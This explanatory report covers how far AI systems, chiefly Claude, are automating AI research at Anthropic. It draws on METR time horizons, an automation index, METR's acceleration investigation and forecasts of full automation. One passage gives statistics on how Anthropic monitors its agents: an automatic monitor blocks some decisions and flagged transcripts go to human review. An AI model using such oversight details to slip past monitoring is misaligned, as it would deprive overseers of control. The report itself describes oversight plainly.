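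Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is weaker, because it covers at most one working day and doesn't show how far a person would get in a week. The test also suits Claude well, because it has a fixed goal and an automatic score, like the tasks AIDE² worked on.

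In another project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude had more to decide. Agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In experiments of this kind, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. The aim is to make it perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers:

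share of gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak model's score).

Two human researchers took roughly a week to recover about 23% of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would reach after training on correct answers. The agents recovered 97%. If those two scores were 60% and 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

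The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times what two people working full time put in over a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents' methods may have suited the models in the experiment more than models in general.

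### Choosing the next step

To test Claude's judgment, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as a model's poor score on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

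The best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of the 129 moments. Mythos Preview did so in 64% of them in April 2026, or about 17 more moments.

These figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If w is the share of moments when the researcher does badly, and the rates of 64% and 20% hold in general, Claude's suggestion is better in a share of cases equal to

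0.64w + 0.20(1 − w).

This exceeds one half only if w is more than about 68%, so Claude would have better judgment overall only if researchers chose badly more than about two thirds of the time.

Anthropic uses the 129 moments mainly to compare models with one another, and by that measure the rise is a modest sign of progress. But the judge was also a Claude model, and it may have favoured newer models partly because they explain their suggestions better.

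### From more code to more research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

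Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody had planned to make them.

Thomas Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa (2026) argued that 8 times as much code does not mean 8 times as much research, but that it still implies a large gain. A simple economic model shows why. Suppose that research output depends on code and on other work, such as thinking and discussion:

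output = code^a × other work^(1−a).

If code and other work matter equally to output, the exponent a is 0.5. Producing 8 times as much code with the same amount of other work then raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person for the same job, useful code rises only fourfold and output doubles.

Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, and finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under every economic model considered. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

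In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, citing METR research in which software developers overestimated how much AI helped them.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

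METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) makes clear that this judgment did not cover Mythos Preview.

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster the models improve, because research also needs computing power to run experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress by raising productivity would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. It offers a guess that progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast, and estimates that a model by the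 AI Futures Project would put the figure at around 8. If the guess of 5 and the staff's estimate of 4 are both right, overall progress should already have been approaching double its old pace.

### An index of automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5 and resembles the levels for self-driving cars. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, AI at AL4 does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at AL5 it works without any human involvement.

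For a training run that keeps crashing, the main stages on the scale might look like this:

| Role of AI | Who does what |
|---|---|
| None (AL0) | An engineer finds the fault and fixes it |
| Assistance | The engineer asks Claude what an error message means |
| Collaboration | The engineer suggests causes, Claude tests them, and they decide together what to try next |
| Leadership | The engineer asks Claude to stop the crashes and supervises its work |
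| Full autonomy (AL5) | Claude notices the crashes and fixes the fault without involving anyone |

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously, so most of the work was still shared between people and Claude.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude then researched how each kind of task gets done and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

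Claude therefore did most of the rating of its own role. Its ratings may have been accurate, but the written records could bias the result even with a careful rater, because an agent logs every command it runs, while two researchers who drop a bad idea over lunch may leave no record. The index can also rise if Claude leads a lot of new work, like the 800 fixes, without taking over anything people used to do. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how important its contributions were, since one decision about what to train can matter more than hundreds of routine repairs.

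Anthropic also released figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks the agents' work afterward. IT之家 reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes about 50 of them to people. People see more than those 50 because engineers also supervise their own agents, but software does most of the central monitoring.

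### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the model runs. METR hired programmers and timed them. In an example from the newsletter Understanding AI, they needed about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by writing code for graphics chips.

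Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, a simple curve for its chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a 12-hour horizon and b = 1, a model would complete 92% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time could rely on it only for tasks of up to three hours.

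The horizons of Claude models have grown quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and the other figures come from Anthropic. Opus 4.6 came out about a year after Sonnet 3.7 and had a time horizon 8 times as long, so the horizon doubled about every four months. Before that, it had been doubling every seven months.

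The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for it. Longer tasks are expensive to add, since someone has to spend days doing each one to measure how long it takes a human. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

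A model with a 16-hour horizon also cannot necessarily replace an employee for two days. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have a clear definition of success, whereas an employee may have to find out what a colleague wants. When METR introduced the measure, it said that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote assistant, and that the link between longer horizons and real-world impact was unclear.

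### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures.

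METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The growth of this score since October 2025, as a multiple of its earlier growth, depends on how METR analyses the data:

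| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A score that had been rising by 10 points a year would now rise by 19, almost two years of progress at the old rate. The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

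Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data on the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from one jump with Mythos Preview. That explanation no longer fits when the newer internal models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

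Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that the strongest evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is likely to stay secret. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

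METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the investigation. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

Whether the factor is above or below two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible cause.

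In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

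METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

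### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals.

An intern normally works on problems someone else has chosen. By that standard, the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project and the model behind OpenAI's October proofs already did an intern's work. A researcher also has to decide which problems deserve attention, so the second goal requires much more than working longer or faster on assigned tasks.

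A job title such as "research intern" is harder to check than an index, because a company could reasonably give its AI that title whether AI leads 5% of its research or 50%. Anthropic's 26% figure has weaknesses, but outsiders can at least ask how the company calculated it and whether it is rising.

### Whether choosing problems is the bottleneck

A common objection is that people still choose the problems, which is the most important part of research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic replies that AI research seldom depends on brilliant new ideas. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is good at that. Anthropic also argues that people could steer far more research even if Claude's judgment never improved, and that models may also learn research taste.

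How far this reply works depends on how much of the work consists of choosing. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing and which Anthropic also cites, gives the limit. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If choosing problems takes 5% of researchers' time and AI does everything else 10 times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of about 6.9. That factor could never exceed 20, however fast the AI became. If choosing problems takes half of the time, the factor is only 1.8 and the limit is 2. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, which implies a high limit. But as execution gets faster, people can start many more projects, and they may need more time to decide which results to trust. Anthropic says that reviewing code has already become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far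 more ideas than they can pursue.

Computing power could also limit how much research speeds up, since experiments take time to run no matter how much a researcher works. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details are redacted.

It also matters whether progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to the rest of research. Epoch AI analyzed several capability measures and found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Scripts can easily check answers in both, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

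That result fits the view that poor judgment and unreliability still hold models back. It is less clear that these weaknesses will hold back AI development in particular, where much of the work is programming and every training run produces scores.

### Forecasts of automated research

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) on an expert workshop, notes that some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming. The figures that Anthropic and METR released later that year give these observers more data to extrapolate from.

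Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate, which extends the trend in Anthropic's automation data. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 50% in early 2027 and 100% in early 2028. A logistic (S-shaped) curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the remaining tasks are harder to automate than the first 26%.

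Cotra considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with faster progress producing better AI researchers, which then speed up progress further. Naively extrapolating from that assumption leads to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. But a doubled rate of progress is not by itself evidence of compounding. If the rate stayed doubled, progress that would have taken ten years would still take five.

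Forecasts from 2026 differ widely, partly because they concern different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, researcher | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
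| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047 |

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel had since changed position, and a major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Like mathematics, AI development has many measurable goals, but the comparison is weaker for choosing research directions, because no tool can check those choices the way Lean checks proofs.

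Erdil gave the estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks later. Erdil sees a substantial chance of very fast change, but the median estimate is more than a decade away. Erdil therefore considers Patel's scenario unlikely but possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute published its results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events. Both groups gave their dates assuming that the milestone comes this century, and they answered in April and May, before the October proofs and METR's investigation. Their milestone is also harder to reach than automated AI research, because it would be delayed if AI still fell short in a single occupation.
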